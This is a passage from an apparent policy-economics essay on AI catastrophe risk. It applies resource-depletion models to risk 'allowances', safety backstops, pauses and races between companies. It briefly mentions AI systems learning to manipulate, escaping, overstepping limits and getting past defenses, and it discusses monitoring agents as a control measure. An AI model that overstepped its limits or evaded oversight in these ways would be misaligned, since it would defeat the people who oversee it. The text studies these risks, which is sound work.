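The owner sells 40 units in the first period, at $60 each, and keeps only 10. Later buyers use those 10 units and 30 units of the substitute. The first-period rent drops from $30 to $20. First-period sales are higher than the 36.7 units the owner would have sold with no substitute and no fall in the digging cost. The owner still holds back some ore because digging will become cheaper. With the substitute at $60 and the digging cost fixed at $40, the owner would sell all 50 units in the first period.

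Each dollar off the substitute's price lowers the first-period price of ore by 50 cents, until the price is so low that the owner keeps nothing. *From Hotelling to Backstop Technology* finds the same pattern in a more general model, where a backstop speeds up depletion and cutting its cost by a dollar lowers the resource's initial price by less than a dollar. A substitute costing more than $80 would change nothing, because the ore would be cheaper anyway.

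These results depend on the substitute arriving later. If it costs $50 and is available only in the second period, the owner sells 45 units of ore in the first period. If it costs $50 in both periods, the owner sells none in the first, because a unit earns $10 now but $30 later, which is worth $15 today. *General Equilibrium Effects of Green Technological Progress* (Long and Staehler, 2014) studies a backstop that is available in both periods. It finds that making the backstop cheaper reduces extraction in both periods, and more in the first, unless the lower cost also raises interest rates enough to reverse the effect.

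So a safe method available today is a reason to save the allowance, even if the method is expensive. If a safe method is only expected later, that can be a reason to use the allowance sooner.

### Risk that buys only an earlier date

Suppose a safety backstop will arrive in T years, and from then on society can take a capability step safely at an extra one-time cost of b. Taking the step now by the risky method brings T extra years of benefits and saves the extra cost. It brings nothing else, because society would have had the capability after year T in any case. The hazard of the step, valued at the risk price, should therefore be no more than

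v(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ + be^(−ρT),

where v is the yearly benefit and ρ the discount rate. The first term is T years of benefits in present value, and the second is the discounted extra cost of the safe method.

The table uses v = 1 and ρ = 3 percent, as before. The last column converts the cap into a probability of catastrophe at the earlier rate of a 10 percent risk for 20 years of benefits.

| Backstop arrives | Cap if it costs nothing extra | Cap if it costs 5 years of benefits | Highest acceptable risk if it costs nothing extra |
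|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.3 years of benefits | 33.3 | 16% |
| In 30 years | 19.8 | 21.8 | 9.9% |
| In 10 years | 8.6 | 12.3 | 4.4% |
| In 3 years | 2.9 | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| Now | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Taking the step in the earlier example today gives up 20 years of benefits, more than twice what it gains if a free backstop is ten years away. Once the backstop exists, the risky method saves only b, so the allowance is then worth at most b.

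The step may become safer before the backstop arrives, so it also makes sense to compare waiting for the backstop with taking the step at its best date. If hazard falls by 10 percent a year, that date is 9.9 years away and the net value is 17.3. Expecting a backstop after that date doesn't change the date, because the backstop removes the same far-off benefits whenever society takes the step. But the step may no longer be worth taking at all. Waiting for a free backstop that arrives in T years is worth 33.3 × e^(−0.03T), which is more than 17.3 unless the backstop is over about 22 years away. If using the safe method means giving up an extra 5 years of benefits, that threshold falls to about 16 years.

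| Yearly rate of fall in hazard | Best date for the risky step | Waiting for a free backstop is better if it arrives within |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Now | 31 years |
| 10% | 9.9 years | 22 years |
| 30% | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 3.1 years | 4 years |

The faster ordinary safety research makes progress, the less there is for a backstop to improve on.

### Using the allowance or keeping it

These comparisons hold the risk price fixed, which suits someone who thinks hazard is bad in itself. If a backstop is close enough, that person would skip the risky step and wait.

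Someone who treats the allowance as a permission gets the opposite advice, which is to use all of it before a safe substitute arrives. After that, any unused allowance is worthless, as oil left in the ground would be if energy were free.

Suppose the allowance is 10 percent, as before, a step's risk is 10 percent today and halves every two years, and a free backstop is four years away. If society uses the whole allowance today, it gets one step four years early. If it waits two years, it gets two steps, each two years early. If it waits all four years, the allowance covers four steps, but the backstop can provide them safely by then, so the allowance gains nothing. Assuming that equally useful and equally dangerous steps never run out, and ignoring discounting, the best time to use the allowance is 1/g years before the backstop arrives (2.9 years in this example), where g is the continuous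 rate at which the risk falls. If the backstop is closer than that, society should use the entire allowance immediately.

Few people would knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to get one capability less than three years early. The permission reading leads to this choice because it treats the size of the allowance as fixed, so the only question left is how to get the most out of it. A regulator who learned that a backstop was three years away would have good reason to cut the allowance, because it was justified by a choice between accepting this much risk and doing without the capability, and that choice would no longer exist.

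### When the backstop may not come

So far the arrival date has been certain. Suppose now that the two-period mine has an even chance of facing the $60 substitute in the second period. The owner should sell 34 units in the first period, slightly less than halfway between the 30 that are best without a substitute and the 40 that are best with one. The table shows the total value to society, after costs, of each choice.

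| Units sold first | Value if the substitute arrives | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2,150 | $2,050 |
| 34 | $2,182 | $2,038 |
| 40 | $2,200 | $1,975 |

Relying on a substitute that fails to appear costs $75, while ignoring one that does appear costs $50. If the substitute is equally likely to appear or not, ignoring it is better on average than relying on it.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, work out the general case, in which a substitute might be invented at any time. Let λ be the chance per year that this happens, p the current price of a resource that costs nothing to extract, and q the price to which it would drop on the day of the invention. Until then, the price has to rise at the rate

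r + λ(1 − q/p).

The second term compensates owners for the chance that the invention will devalue what they hold. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the yearly chance of invention is 10 percent, and the invention would halve the price, the price has to rise by 10 percent a year.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz show that if a society doesn't know when a substitute for a resource will be invented, it can't plan correctly around the average arrival date or any other single date. A society that knows the date plans to run out of the resource on a particular day. One that doesn't know should always keep some in reserve until the invention arrives, or it may be "caught with no resource and no substitute". This result assumes that the last units of the resource are extremely valuable.

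Uncertainty about when a substitute will be invented favors saving the resource when the stock is large. An early invention then makes little difference, because society still has plenty of the cheap resource left, while a late one is costly. But when the stock is small, uncertainty can make it best to use the resource faster at first, provided buyers can cut back fairly easily when prices are high. The two economists were surprised by this result, which they explain by noting that when there is little of the resource, saving more of it already requires a painful sacrifice. An AI risk allowance that covers only a step or two may be closer to this case, so not knowing when a backstop will arrive isn't by itself a reason to save the allowance.

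The history of nuclear power shows the risk of relying on a particular backstop. Nordhaus calculated in 1973 that breeder reactors would start to take over around 2020 and that all energy would come from nuclear power after 2120. Four decades later, Fouquet (2015) noted in a review, *The Allocation of Energy Resources in the Very Long Run*, that people still saw breeders as very expensive and that fusion, the other candidate, was not yet a realistic backstop. The energy economist Aviel Verbruggen calls the choice of nuclear power "unfounded".

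Nordhaus warned that using this kind of analysis would be very misleading if there was no backstop. He also tested the effect of making some of the technologies a hundred times more expensive. Doing this to those that were still speculative or in early development raised the price of refined petroleum by less than 10 percent. Doing it to those that existed only in pilot plants, including breeders and shale oil, more than doubled the price of gasoline. His low oil prices therefore depended less on any one technology than on at least some of them working.

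Beliefs about the switch can also change abruptly. In 1861 a British geologist estimated that the country's coal would last 1,100 years at the current rate of use. Four years later, the economist William Stanley Jevons, who expected use to keep growing, estimated that it would last about 80 years. Fouquet estimates that the rent on coal rose from around 40 percent of its pre-tax price in 1857 to 70 percent in 1872, though he acknowledges that this may be a coincidence. In five centuries of British data, he finds that energy markets mostly ignored resource limits until a crisis, and then perhaps overreacted.

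For AI, how much society loses if a hoped-for backstop never arrives depends on what it did while it waited. Suppose hazard falls by 10 percent a year and society delays the risky step past its best date because a free backstop may arrive in year 15. If the backstop arrives, the step is worth 21.3, compared with 17.3 on the best date. If it doesn't, society takes the step in year 15, when the hazard is 22 percent of today's, and the step is worth 16.8. The loss is small because the step became safer during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the backstop arriving is above about 12 percent.

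A society that uses up its allowance because it expects a backstop can lose far more if the backstop fails. In the example where the risk of a step halves every two years, the allowance that covers one step today would cover 32 in ten years, if each step were as dangerous as the others. The society would have to give up those steps or break its own limit.

Holding off can also go on too long. Färnstrand Damsgaard (2010), in *Exhaustible Resources, Technology Choice and Industrialization of Developing Countries*, cites a model in which the hope of a better backstop technology can be valuable enough that society never adopts one. She also notes that in some models the backstop arrives by itself, while in others its arrival date depends on research spending. Safe AI is surely like the second group, so when it arrives depends partly on whether anyone is working on it.

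### Mathematical guarantees

No safety backstop for AI exists yet. To count as one, a proposal must provide roughly the same capability as the risky method, and developing it must use little of the allowance.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, which set out to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The plan was to show that AI could help run things like energy grids and supply chains with much less risk than access to a general-purpose chatbot would carry. Part of the money was for a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose.

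ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the specialized systems needed would probably "come online soon by default". ARIA later redirected the program's applications toward cybersecurity. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

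Since May 2026 the program has focused more narrowly on building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write software and prove mathematically that it is correct. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

The program could be very useful, but it is no longer a backstop in the sense used here. A proof that a firewall works makes some attacks harder, but it doesn't show that the AI that wrote the firewall is safe or replace the next capability step. The program lowers the hazard of a given level of AI, much like other defenses. It also relies on frontier models that companies have already taken risks to build. Dalrymple expects those companies to use the tools to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard for an AI to cheat. So better tools could speed up the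 steps that a backstop was supposed to make unnecessary.

### An AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, want to build an AI with no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about the consequences of an action. In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in the design.

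*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's models may pick up human drives or learn to manipulate as they are trained to imitate human text and then to produce answers that people approve of. Scientist AI's training data would instead distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Its training would also never reward it for the consequences of its answers. A separate guardrail would use the system's own predictions to withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm.

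To cause a catastrophe despite the guardrail, the system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The central theorem is that the chance of training such a system is at most

C × R.

All possible predictors are grouped by how far they are from honest predictions. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For instance, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training can make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

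Those two numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The theorem follows from simple algebra once C and R are known to be small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because very few patterns of error would add up to a harmful plan, and that C is small because training contains no signal that points toward such plans. Both arguments are reasonable, but modern AI training is very good at finding rare things, and someone would still have to show that it doesn't find these patterns by accident. The paper also specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

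One critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, expects a Scientist AI to suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. In reply to a similar worry, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can predict consequences without having been selected for bringing them about.

Even if the argument holds, it covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. These gaps affect whether Scientist AI would be a full substitute. An honest predictor could suggest hypotheses to medical researchers and might provide many of the benefits people want from superintelligence, but it wouldn't do the work that companies want from agents. LawZero also plans to use Scientist AI to monitor and block other companies' agents, which would make risky steps safer without replacing them.

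A predictor powerful enough to replace frontier models would itself be a step up in capability. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the hazard from hidden goals would be tiny. But the predictor could help someone design a weapon or an ordinary, goal-directed superintelligence, and that hazard would still use up the allowance.

### An AI that aligns its successors

Many AI researchers hope to use AI to work out how to make AI safe. Developers would build a system that is better at alignment research than the best humans but still weak enough for people to control. If they could trust its work, it would find out how to make the next system safe, and that system would do the same for its successor.

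Reaching this backstop uses up the most allowance. In Gan's scenario, where the risk at full speed is 75 percent, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes in the lower half of the capability range. If the AI researcher arrived exactly halfway through that range, reaching it at full speed would carry about a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. It could then remove much of the remaining hazard, so the plan might still be better than continuing without it. But society can't treat the AI researcher as a safe alternative that will arrive if people wait.

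It is unclear how far along the capability range such a system would be. In a 2026 test, researchers gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Alignment research needs the same kind of judgment that those questions required, and a system that has it may be considerably more capable than today's.

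Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think the plan fails for this reason. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. The second point seems too strong for work that people can test piece by piece, such as proofs and experiments on weaker models. The objection is much harder to answer when the claim is that a method will still work on a system smarter than any that exists.

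### Smarter human researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to make people smarter. They write that humans come "pre-aligned" because even the smartest share everyone else's basic social motives. Researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice their own errors well enough to solve alignment without first learning from a disaster. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page, lists possible methods, including selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, and brain-computer interfaces, but adds, "We don't claim this would be easy or guaranteed".

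Human enhancement uses the least of the allowance of the four proposals, because it needs no stronger AI. It is also probably the slowest. People born from selected or edited embryos would need two decades or more to grow up and train. Methods for adults could be quicker, but they are speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to do the work. They consider the idea the most promising they know of, but recommend trying several approaches that don't involve AI.

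Bostrom points out that the two authors propose a ban with no time limit even though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. A backstop, here a safe method of building it, makes these positions consistent, because they would end the ban once such a method existed, however long that took.

With the earlier example's inputs, a backstop 30 years away is not worth waiting for, because the limit is 22 years when hazard falls by 10 percent a year. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject those inputs. They say of the leading AI companies that "they will just kill us", and see very little progress on alignment. If the risky step is almost certain to end in catastrophe and isn't getting safer, getting its benefits 30 years earlier can't justify taking it, and a slow and uncertain backstop is far better than none.

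The plan saves the allowance only if AI companies stop in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it can't run alongside AI development. If the companies carried on, they would probably reach superintelligence before the enhanced researchers worked out how to make it safe.

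## The danger that continues during a wait

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan could take decades, and existing AI systems might stay in use the whole time. The rule for choosing the best date for a single step includes the hazard of the step and the benefits lost by delaying it, but not the hazard during the wait. If existing AI is dangerous enough, waiting for a safer step can add more risk than it removes.

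### Slower steps and longer exposure

With safety knowledge, S, included, Gan's equation for the monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

As before, h(F) is the state hazard, and k(F)Ḟ is the step hazard per unit of capability times the speed at which capability rises. Every increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves both terms.

If people learn nothing during the extra time, slowing down only adds months of exposure to the state hazard, as in the earlier example where a step took twenty months instead of ten.

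If researchers learn during a slow step, they know more by the time its later parts happen. Suppose the step would again add 0.10 without any learning, capability rises evenly, and safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month at either speed. The last column shows how much of the hazard a month of research must remove for the slower step to be safer.

| State hazard per month | Total over 10 months, no learning | Total over 20 months, no learning | Monthly reduction needed |
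|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Any |
| 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 6.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 10.4% |

If existing AI adds no hazard, any learning favors the slower step. If it adds 1 percent a month, researchers have to remove more than a tenth of the hazard every month for the slower step to be as safe as the faster one.

### The value of a month

The same comparison works for a pause. Suppose a company stops advancing for one month and then continues exactly as it would have, a month late. During the pause, researchers add m to safety knowledge, which lowers all later hazard by roughly the fraction m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month saves about mA. But the current model also stays in use for an extra month. If w is its state hazard, after allowing for what researchers already know, the month saves on balance

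mA − w.

Gan calls this the value of a month. If w is zero, a pause lowers the risk whenever researchers learn anything. If m is zero, a pause only adds exposure.

Gan works this out for the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, where the 75 percent risk at full speed is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, which removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. The first model in the scenario is fairly safe, with a state hazard of about 0.002 a month. The value of a month at the start is therefore

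0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

That one month reduces the hazard by more than a 10 percent allowance (0.105), but the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 72 percent because so much hazard remains.

The table applies Gan's formulas to later dates.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (mA) | Added by standing still (w) | Value of the month |
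|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause reaches zero in month 15.9, and a pause that starts later adds to the risk. Two thirds of the hazard is still ahead at that point, but the model in use is by then so dangerous that a month of pausing adds about 0.08 to the hazard, some 35 times as much as at the start.

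The turning point depends somewhat on what the company does during the pause. Pausing helps until month 16.7 if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, but only until month 14.8 if it uses everything to serve customers.

### What the scenario assumes

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including its guess that a cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assumes that the cap works like a 12-month pause at the start, then picks the rate of learning that makes such a pause produce exactly 40 percent. The 8.3 percent a month restates that guessed drop, so the figures aren't evidence that a month of waiting is worth this much.

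The sign of the result is more robust than its size, at least early on. If safety research is less productive but the hazard stays the same, waiting a month at the start is still worthwhile as long as researchers remove more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard, a fiftieth of the fitted rate. By month 15, they have to remove 4.8 percent, more than half the fitted rate. For someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 10 percent and shrinks every hazard in the table by the same factor, waiting a month at the start is worth about 0.009, and the turning point doesn't move.

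The late reversal depends on a more doubtful assumption, that the danger ends once AI reaches the top of the scenario's range. Gan suggests that AI at that level, if still under control, could help align its successors, in which case finishing quickly would end the danger sooner. If the finished AI stays dangerous, a late pause looks better, because what researchers learn during it continues to protect people afterward.

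A pause also postpones exposure to more dangerous AI. Suppose the AI now in use adds 0.1 percentage points of state hazard a year, and the next generation would add 0.3 percentage points a year for as long as people used it. Over any fixed period, each year of waiting then lowers the total state hazard by 0.2 percentage points. State hazard is a reason to hurry only if the next generation, or one soon after it, would be safer than the AI now in use.

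In Gan's model, a company also can't withdraw its newest AI system and go back to an older one. Going back would reduce w considerably if most of the danger came from use of the newer system, but much less if someone could steal the newer one or it had already escaped.

### Faster progress as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend the idea of hurrying toward safety to technology as a whole. They argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, or leaves it unchanged.

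They start with the case where hazard depends only on the current level of technology. Society has to pass through each level, and the total hazard from a level is its yearly hazard times the years spent there. If a dangerous stretch of technology lasts 50 years at 0.2 percent a year, it adds 0.10 to the total hazard. At double the speed, it lasts 25 years and adds 0.05. People living through the faster version may see the yearly hazard rise sooner and conclude that speed is making the world more dangerous, even though the total is lower.

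Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model. Even a hazard of 0.1 percent a year produces a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years, and eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might fall a lot, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

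All this helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain however fast or slowly technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic because, as in Jones's model, people become less willing to gamble with their lives as they get richer, so a sensible government gives up more consumption to reduce risk. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, as some economists think pollution does. The long-run chance of survival is above zero only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than it would if every doubling of consumption added the same amount to well-being.

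In the paper's numerical example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small, and on the same numbers, waiting before taking a particular step in AI can still make sense. Waiting five years at a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.005 to cumulative hazard. If the step carries a 10 percent risk today and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the same wait reduces it by 0.041. The state hazard would have to be about eight times as high to cancel that reduction.

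The results are less favorable to speed when the danger comes from taking steps. If hazard is proportional to speed, as in Gan's equation, going faster leaves the total step hazard unchanged. If it grows with the square of speed, going twice as fast halves the time but quadruples the hazard, so the total doubles. According to a passage from a later version of the paper, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed may then be limited, but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of the December version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping forever, but it has much less bearing on a two-year pause.

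### Whether safety comes with time or with progress

The case that matters most to the argument about waiting is a counterexample Trammell and Aschenbrenner give to their own result. In it, safety improves as time passes, whatever happens to technology. The hazard in year t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)².

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 0.02 over the entire future, which is about a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and a catastrophe is certain, because dangerous technology arrives before the safeguards do.

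The simplest case for waiting depends on this exogenous fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore show that the case needs safety to come from something other than general technological progress and the wealth it brings, not that the case is wrong. Their counterexample fits AI better than their main model does if alignment research can continue while capability stands still, but the main model fits better if safety research needs stronger models or a much richer society to pay for it.

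Their conclusion also depends on good policy. In a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed what someone would have to believe to prefer faster AI development purely to reduce risk: AI will soon speed up technology of all kinds; most of the hazard comes from the state of technology, or else rises not much faster than in proportion to speed; and policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety, even if they care little about the distant future.

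The last condition is hard to accept. Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy on existential risk far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this view and reply that slowing down reduces risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, though, the failure wouldn't have to last long.

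They also say the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. A pause limited to the most capable models, while work on vaccines and alignment continues, is only partly a targeted slowdown of this sort, because those models might have sped up work on vaccines.

### Rivals who would have to wait too

Even if waiting would make everyone safer, a company may not want to wait while its rivals advance. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in a game between two firms. Each can choose any speed at any moment, from a full pause to a fixed top speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed slower than the firms' top speed, regardless of what they do. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

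In this game, the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the firms. Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. If two firms start at the threshold and race for a year, they then have to pause for another year before it catches up, and the hazard continues for both years.

Whether the firms race or pace depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, in that neither firm would gain by changing course alone, and lasting pacing by both firms is not. When the hazard is high, the reverse is true. In between, either can be an equilibrium, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries.

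Faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as the threshold rises, and they give up less profit when it rises faster. Suppose two firms are at the threshold, racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that if the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together once the hazard exceeds 10 percent a year. If the threshold rises at nine tenths of their top speed, pacing together is better once the hazard exceeds 2 percent a year.

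But when the hazard is fairly low, racing remains an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can go. The hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that is level with a racing rival would face the same danger if it paused, and would also lose profit. Two firms can therefore race past a threshold even though following it would have slowed them both only slightly.

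Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. The longer a new model stays inside a company before release, the further ahead the company can get before its rival responds. This supports Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators in, since they could see models that customers can't.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three companies and maximizes their joint payoff, a reduction of just 0.0025 is enough to justify the month. Most of the difference comes from each company's hope of winning commercial leadership by finishing early. Under the common rule, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75 to 6 percent.

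Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the speed in the AI Futures Project's scenario, so the 0.083 is not an observation of how real companies behave. The model also doesn't include any foreign rival, which is why the common rule can take almost six years. If the common rule is allowed to add at most 12 months, the risk is still 47 percent.

Faster safety progress has a less welcome effect in this model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But because speed is then less dangerous, the companies put more computing power into capability research, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

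On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan's model implies that the accord won't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by going faster. The audits could lower the risk, though, by improving safety work.

### Whether a one-year lead is long enough

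Competition between countries may limit how long anyone can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Whether a year is enough depends on how productive safety research is.

Gan considers a government that promises to keep the combined hazard from all companies at or below 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. In the scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research. That is about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve the hazard 5.8 times.

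With every chip devoted to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted rate of learning, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and may be 12 months late, so 30 months are available. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

The calculation is generous because it assumes the company uses every chip for safety, which would leave none for development. Gan therefore also looks for a workable plan. In it, the company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the total risk is 8 percent. But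 customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and few companies would agree to that. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level.

If half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless by the end, even the fitted productivity isn't enough for this plan. A government that insists on the cap may have to accept a much longer delay than it expected. When companies keep to the cap by slowing down and moving the freed computing power to safety, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

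Gan's fitted productivity comes from a guess, so nobody knows which of these cases is real. A government that can't rule out the worse ones should decide in advance whether it would give up the cap or the lead.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Bostrom worries that AI might advance explosively after a pause. Algorithms and computing power could both keep improving in the meantime, and people would have had less time to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control them anymore.

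Gan's scenario shows how large the effect could be. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's pause a company has four times as much. If it resumes research with its usual half of that computing power, it covers the whole capability range in about 11 months instead of 18.

In the model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The pause adds 0.028 of state hazard, but faster progress afterward shortens the time spent with the most dangerous AI models, which removes 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the AI model in use during the wait is too dangerous.

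The result requires step hazard to be strictly proportional to speed, but Bostrom worries that explosive progress would be more dangerous than the same progress at a steady pace. Gan agrees that, if so, the catch-up could add risk. Bostrom seems more likely to be right here, since people need time to notice and respond to a problem, and a faster company gives them less.

But a company can use its extra computing power for safety research instead of speed. After a year's pause, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for this research. The chips that would cause Bostrom's explosion can then make each later step safer. The plan for keeping both promises works this way, and a company following it learns almost as fast during development as it would if it did only safety research.

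For that to happen, the restrictions have to continue after the pause. An unrestricted company would probably use much of the stockpile to catch up, particularly if its rivals had stockpiles too. Regulators would have to limit capability research for as long as development lasted, and distinguish it from safety research, which is harder than distinguishing training from serving customers. A limit on chips would do little about better algorithms found during the pause, which would let a company advance faster with the same share of computing power.

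### Other side effects

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire regardless of how much anyone learns. The world would be exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI, and to other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. A pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Enforcing it could require a strong system of control that pushes society toward totalitarianism. If people demand a pause, don't get one, and nothing terrible happens, the public may stop listening to warnings. But an unsuccessful campaign might still bring more money for safety research.

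Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, but he does test what happens if the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. Doubling everyone's yearly chance of dying, from 2.5 to 5 percent, only modestly shortens the best pause in his model.

Some of these harms, most clearly misuse of existing AI, grow with every month of waiting, so they belong in w. Others, such as the system of control or the loss of trust after a pause that seems pointless, come mostly from having a pause at all. These count against very short pauses and repeated ones. If starting a pause adds 0.02 to cumulative hazard, and each month then removes 0.009, as in the 10 percent risk version of Gan's scenario, the pause has to last more than two months to reduce hazard overall.

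## Whether the hazard per capability step is falling

Every calculation of how long to wait needs a value for g, the yearly rate at which the hazard of a step falls. So far those values have been guesses. To measure g, someone would have to compare the hazard of the same capability step at two dates.

### The same step at two dates

The ratio between a step's hazards at two dates doesn't depend on how anyone scores capability, but a comparison between different steps does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, scores them by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose that raising the horizon from 1 hour to 2 carried a hazard of 0.01, and raising it from 8 hours to 16 carried 0.02. Someone who measures capability in doublings will find that the hazard per unit has doubled, while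 someone who measures it in hours will find that it has fallen by three quarters, from 0.01 to 0.0025. Both are right, because there is no correct unit. But if going from 1 hour to 2 would carry a hazard of only 0.005 today, they will agree that this step has become half as hazardous.

Nobody has measured the hazard per capability step. The leading company can take each step only once, with the methods available at the time. Its rivals take the same step months later, but by then the world already has the capability, and their safeguards are often weaker. A difference in hazard between the leader and a rival could therefore have little to do with progress in safety.

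The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the hazard per capability step. If ten steps have passed without a catastrophe, a hazard as high as 0.30 per step (a 26 percent chance of catastrophe at each step) is compatible with that record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01 would take about 300 steps without a catastrophe.

The remaining evidence is indirect. For an AI that acts against its developers' wishes, the hazard is roughly the product of three factors: how often it oversteps its limits, how likely it is to get past the defenses when it does, and how likely the result is to be catastrophic. Most alignment tests measure only the first factor.

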